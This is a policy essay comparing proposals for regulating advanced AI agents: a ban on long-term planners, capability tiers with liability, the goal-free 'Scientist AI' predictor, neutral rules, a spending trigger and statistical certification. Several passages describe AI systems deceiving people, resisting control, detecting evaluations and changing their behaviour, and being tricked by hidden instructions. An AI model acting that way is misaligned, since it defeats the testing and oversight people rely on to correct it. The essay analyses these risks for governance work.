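Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make the most restrictive proposal in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*. They would forbid developers to build "sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

Cohen and colleagues start with reinforcement learning. If an advanced system's goal is to maximise a reward that people can withhold, it has a reason to stop them from withholding it if it gets the chance. They think that other long-term planners would also have reasons to deceive people and resist control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this. A test in a sealed environment can't show what an agent would do with a real opportunity to escape, and giving it that opportunity is dangerous. If testing can't separate safe agents from dangerous ones, a regulator can't decide case by case which to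 license.

The point about testing has gained support. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. The point about reward is less secure, because a system trained with rewards does not necessarily end up pursuing them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model can behave as intended in training while learning a different goal. But a planner with an unknown goal may be no safer than one that pursues reward.

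A ban would also be hard to write. Planning ability comes in degrees, and a developer may not know how well a model plans until after training it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that capabilities are hardest to measure during training, when some of the dangers may arise. They also warn that if a dangerous property triggers the law, developers have a reason not to look for it, like the lender that saves money by not testing its credit model. Controls on resources avoid this problem because a regulator can count chips without knowing what a model can do. But the ban then depends on a compute threshold, an increasingly poor proxy for capability.

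*Position* (2025) suggests regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take on their own. Regulators could observe these sequences more easily than planning ability. But a developer could get around such a rule by adding a confirmation button every ten steps, which users could click without reading.

### Making tools the cheaper option

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes using liability as well as prohibition. The essay gives his personal views, not those of the Future of Life Institute, an affiliated non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

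Aguirre thinks that the most serious risks come from systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that systems lacking one of these are easier to manage. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. He would make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable, so that they pay for harm even if they were careful. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could claim a "safe harbour" and remain under ordinary liability, which usually requires an injured person to prove fault.

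Suppose an agent is worth $100 million to its developer and causes $60 million of harm on average, while a tool for the same customers is worth $70 million and causes $10 million. If the developer pays only for harm where victims can prove fault, and they can prove it for a fifth of the harm, the developer earns 100 − 12 = $88 million from the agent and 70 − 2 = $68 million from the tool, so it builds the agent. Under strict liability, the developer pays for all the harm and earns 100 − 60 = $40 million from the agent and 70 − 10 = $60 million from the tool, so it builds the tool.

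This incentive weakens when the harm is larger than the company could ever pay for. Aguirre accepts that liability is not the right way to prevent large-scale risks, so he also proposes licences:

- Systems strong in none of the three properties have no duties.
- Systems strong in one may need a safety case before release, depending on their use.
- Systems strong in two need registration before training, and a safety case and independent audits before release.
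- Systems strong in all three need approval before training, and guarantees that include an off switch nobody can remove.
- Any model above 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use, is prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap.

Setting tiers by the number of strong properties treats those properties as interchangeable. By Aguirre's definitions, GPT-4 is strong only in generality and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is strong only in intelligence, so both would be in the second tier. He concedes that some uses need an exception, and that an expert virology system, for instance, should probably be in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

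The definition of autonomy causes more trouble because it includes any system that people can easily make perform long tasks without much supervision. Without that clause, a developer could sell a passive model and let customers add the autonomy. But Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. If so, a general expert assistant belongs in the strictest licensed tier even if it is passive when sold, and the scheme mainly favours narrow models.

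Companies may also combine tools into a system that is no longer just a tool. Aguirre recommends composite systems whose parts people can monitor, with no single part close to human-level generality, but the whole could still have all three properties. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. Aguirre's caps partly address this by counting the compute behind every model that contributes to an output, so dividing a system does not lower its total. But a regulator still has to find out that a customer has combined the parts.

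Aguirre would enforce the caps through the small number of companies that make advanced chips. Their chips could report their location and stop working unless they regularly received permission to continue. He also wants the United States and China to agree on the limits, since a developer could otherwise move abroad. He expects the caps to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper.

Aguirre believes that tools can provide almost everything people want from AI. He accepts that some cures would take longer, and calls this a real drawback, but argues that a society that waits can still build more powerful systems later. Patients who die in the meantime would not benefit from those systems. So whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which Bengio and colleagues consider very difficult to establish.

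### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio and Michael Cohen, who both worked on the proposed ban, described a system to build instead, called "Scientist AI", in a 2025 paper with other researchers. They argue that an AI system needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act to escape human control, and that removing any one of these should prevent most such risks. Scientist AI would have no goals, and its only actions would be to answer questions by estimating how likely statements are to be true.

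Two features of Scientist AI's training are meant to keep it from developing goals. First, if a company states that its product is safe, the training data record that the company said so, and the model has to judge separately whether the claim is true. This should teach the model to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Second, training never rewards the model for the effects of its predictions. A model rewarded for correct forecasts of bank runs might learn to publish alarming forecasts that cause them. Scientist AI would gain nothing by causing a run because it would learn from a fixed set of data.

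Developers could also use the predictor to check an agent. If the agent tried to install a software update, the predictor would estimate the chance of serious harm, and ordinary code would block the update if the chance was too high.

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues give a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

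If all possible predictors are grouped by how badly they do on the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, before training favours some over others. *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

The researchers expect *R* to be small because a predictor would have to underestimate harm consistently across many questions to cause the kind of disaster they have in mind. They expect *C* to be small because training does not reward such underestimation. Both are arguments from plausibility. The design is also incomplete. For example, the researchers set requirements for the step that labels statements in the data but do not provide an algorithm for it.

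The strongest objection, raised in the 2025 paper itself, is that a user could repeatedly ask the predictor what an agent would do to achieve a goal and have other software carry out the answers. The researchers suggest using a second copy of the predictor to screen questions and answers, but say laws are also needed. The 2026 guarantee does not cover agents built around the predictor, deliberate misuse, or interactions between several predictors. A law that exempted non-agentic models would therefore need a separate rule for the software around them. *AI Safety* (2026) similarly treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection, alongside checks on the whole system.

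It is also too early to require this design. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that most attempts to make AI safe by design differ considerably from how developers train leading models. When Bengio and colleagues made their proposal in 2025, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on specialised problems, with much smaller networks. Governments could instead favour Scientist AI by funding research on it, without forcing developers to adopt a design that may not work at scale.

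### The case for neutrality

In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue that laws should generally not choose between designs. They wrote the paper for CERRE, a European think tank, with support or input from Amazon, Microsoft, the technology company TCS and the Belgian regulator IBPT. These organisations are not responsible for the contents, but Amazon and Microsoft sell AI services and have an interest in the rules the paper criticises.

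Technological neutrality can mean giving equal treatment to technologies that do the same job, writing laws that survive technical change, or letting customers choose the winners. Meyers and colleagues think all three lead to similar advice, which is that legislators should define products by what they do, specify results instead of methods, and let regulators fill in the details.

Even wording that looks neutral can favour one technology. In 2002 the EU defined a communications service as one that mainly carries signals over a network. Meyers and colleagues report that this covered traditional phone calls but not internet calling services, so phone companies had duties that some of their competitors did not have. The EU later changed the definition.

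Meyers and colleagues see a similar risk in the AI Act, which largely assumes that one company makes a model, another builds a system with it and a third uses the system. Many products now combine models from several companies, and agents that move between tasks don't fit the Act's categories well. If the law fixes each company's role, it can favour products that fit the expected chain. Meyers and colleagues would still give one company the main responsibility before release, but afterwards would require every company involved to share information about failures. The Act does not currently require developers of general-purpose models below the systemic-risk tier to monitor them after release.

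Their principle has exceptions. A law may treat a technology differently to keep companies accountable, to prevent them from gaming the rules, to make the law easier to administer, or because a technical feature is a reasonable proxy for risk. Cohen and Aguirre would say that autonomy is such a feature, so the last exception could cover their case. The two sides disagree less about neutrality than about whether the evidence against autonomous systems is strong enough to justify an exception.

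Neutral rules are also harder for small companies to follow. A developer has to work out what a general principle requires, perhaps in discussions with a regulator, but can follow a specific rule without a legal department.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to use a company's spending to decide whether the rules apply to it, which would avoid most of the arguments about definitions. Their sample law covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. The duties could range from publishing safety information to undergoing inspections as strict as those at nuclear plants.

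This approach can address dangers that tests of a single model would miss. A company might have one model that is a skilled agent but knows nothing secret about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has such knowledge. The two could be dangerous together even if each seems acceptable alone. A company could also let a rival steal a powerful training method, and no test of its models would reveal that risk.

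A covered company stays covered even if it chooses a safer architecture, so any reason to build a tool instead of an agent would have to come from the sample law's duties rather than its trigger. The law isn't completely neutral, though, because it counts only spending on models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks. A carmaker that spent $3 billion on self-driving software would probably not be covered.

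A developer might divide its spending among several companies to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few developers. Another objection is that smaller companies may one day build dangerous models too. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the largest developers would still need special rules, but admit they have no very good answer for the smaller ones.

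### Testing results instead of designs

Under a performance rule, someone has to decide what result is good enough. Levy and Perl (2026) propose a two-stage process in *Bounding the Black Box*. First, a regulator publicly sets an acceptable failure rate and the conditions in which it applies, such as glare or a scratched lens for an emergency-braking camera. Like a speed limit, this rate reflects how much risk society will accept. The developer then tests whether the system meets it, without anyone having to look inside the model.

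The test starts with a picture that the model classifies correctly, such as one of a pedestrian. Software makes many copies with small random changes and, for each copy, records the highest score the model gives to any wrong answer. If those scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the tester can calculate the chance that a wrong answer will score high enough to count as a failure. Suppose the scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a score of 0.50 counts as a failure. That is six standard deviations above the average, so the chance is about one in a billion. The tester repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

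The method can estimate the rate of a failure that never occurred in the test, but it assumes that the far end of the curve has the same shape as the middle. Small errors have a large effect there. If the standard deviation were 0.06, the chance would be about one in 3.5 million, nearly 300 times higher. Levy and Perl's method checks whether the scores fit the curve, but a few thousand scores provide little evidence about one-in-a-billion events.

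The method's estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1 percent for small aircraft collision-avoidance networks. If that means one percentage point, the method is accurate enough to check a limit of one failure in 20, but not the limit of one in a billion per hour that Levy and Perl borrow from aviation for their illustrative braking example.

The margin for sampling error is another obstacle. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, which for 99 percent confidence requires this many pictures:

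*n* = ln(100) ÷ (2 × margin²)

The method requires about 23,000 pictures for a margin of one percentage point and about 2.3 billion billion for a margin of one in a billion, so it is much more practical for common failures than for rare disasters.

A certificate also covers only the conditions the regulator chose. It would not show how the car responds to something its developers never considered, and it excludes deliberate attacks. Language models pose another problem because their scores often don't follow the bell curve when testers add typing errors. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing or changing the conditions until the scores fit. So even a test that mentions no architecture would favour narrow systems that work with sensor data.

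Opaque models would also benefit, since their developers would not have to explain them. Models that change often would benefit because developers could repeat the same automated test after each update. But if Cohen and colleagues are right that tests can't expose a deceptive planner, the automated test can't either.

### The options compared

| Option | What triggers the duty | Which design gains | Part of control it serves | How it could fail |
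|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on advanced planners | Planning ability, or the resources needed to create it | Passive systems and short-term planners | Stopping | Nobody can measure planning ability before training |
| Tiers and liability | Autonomy, generality and intelligence | Narrow or passive tools | Limiting and stopping | Customers combine tools into an agent |
| Support for Scientist AI | Whether training gives a model goals | Predictors that only answer questions | Predicting, and limiting other systems | Users build an agent around the predictor |
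| Neutral duties | What a product does and the harm it could cause | None on purpose, but often designs that are easy to test | Depends on the duty | The law treats unequal risks equally |
| Company trigger | Yearly spending on general-purpose AI | Narrow models, and anything from smaller companies | Mainly inspecting | A small company builds a dangerous model |
| Statistical certificate | A use for which a regulator sets a failure rate | Narrow systems with sensor data, even if opaque | Predicting | The failure is very rare or outside the tested conditions |

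These options would leave much unresolved for an insurer's claims agent that reads emails and makes payments. The ban would probably not apply, because settling one claim takes little long-term planning. Under Aguirre's scheme, the agent's tier would depend on whether regulators assessed the claims product or the general-purpose model inside it. The company trigger would cover the model's developer but not the insurer. A certificate might show how often the agent misreads a form, but not whether a dishonest claimant could trick it with a hidden instruction.

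A rule that no software may pay more than $1,000 without a person's approval would limit the damage directly. It would apply equally to an agent and a fixed workflow, and the insurer could enforce it with a few lines of code. But legislators or regulators would have to write a separate limit for each use, and they can do that only for harms they foresee.
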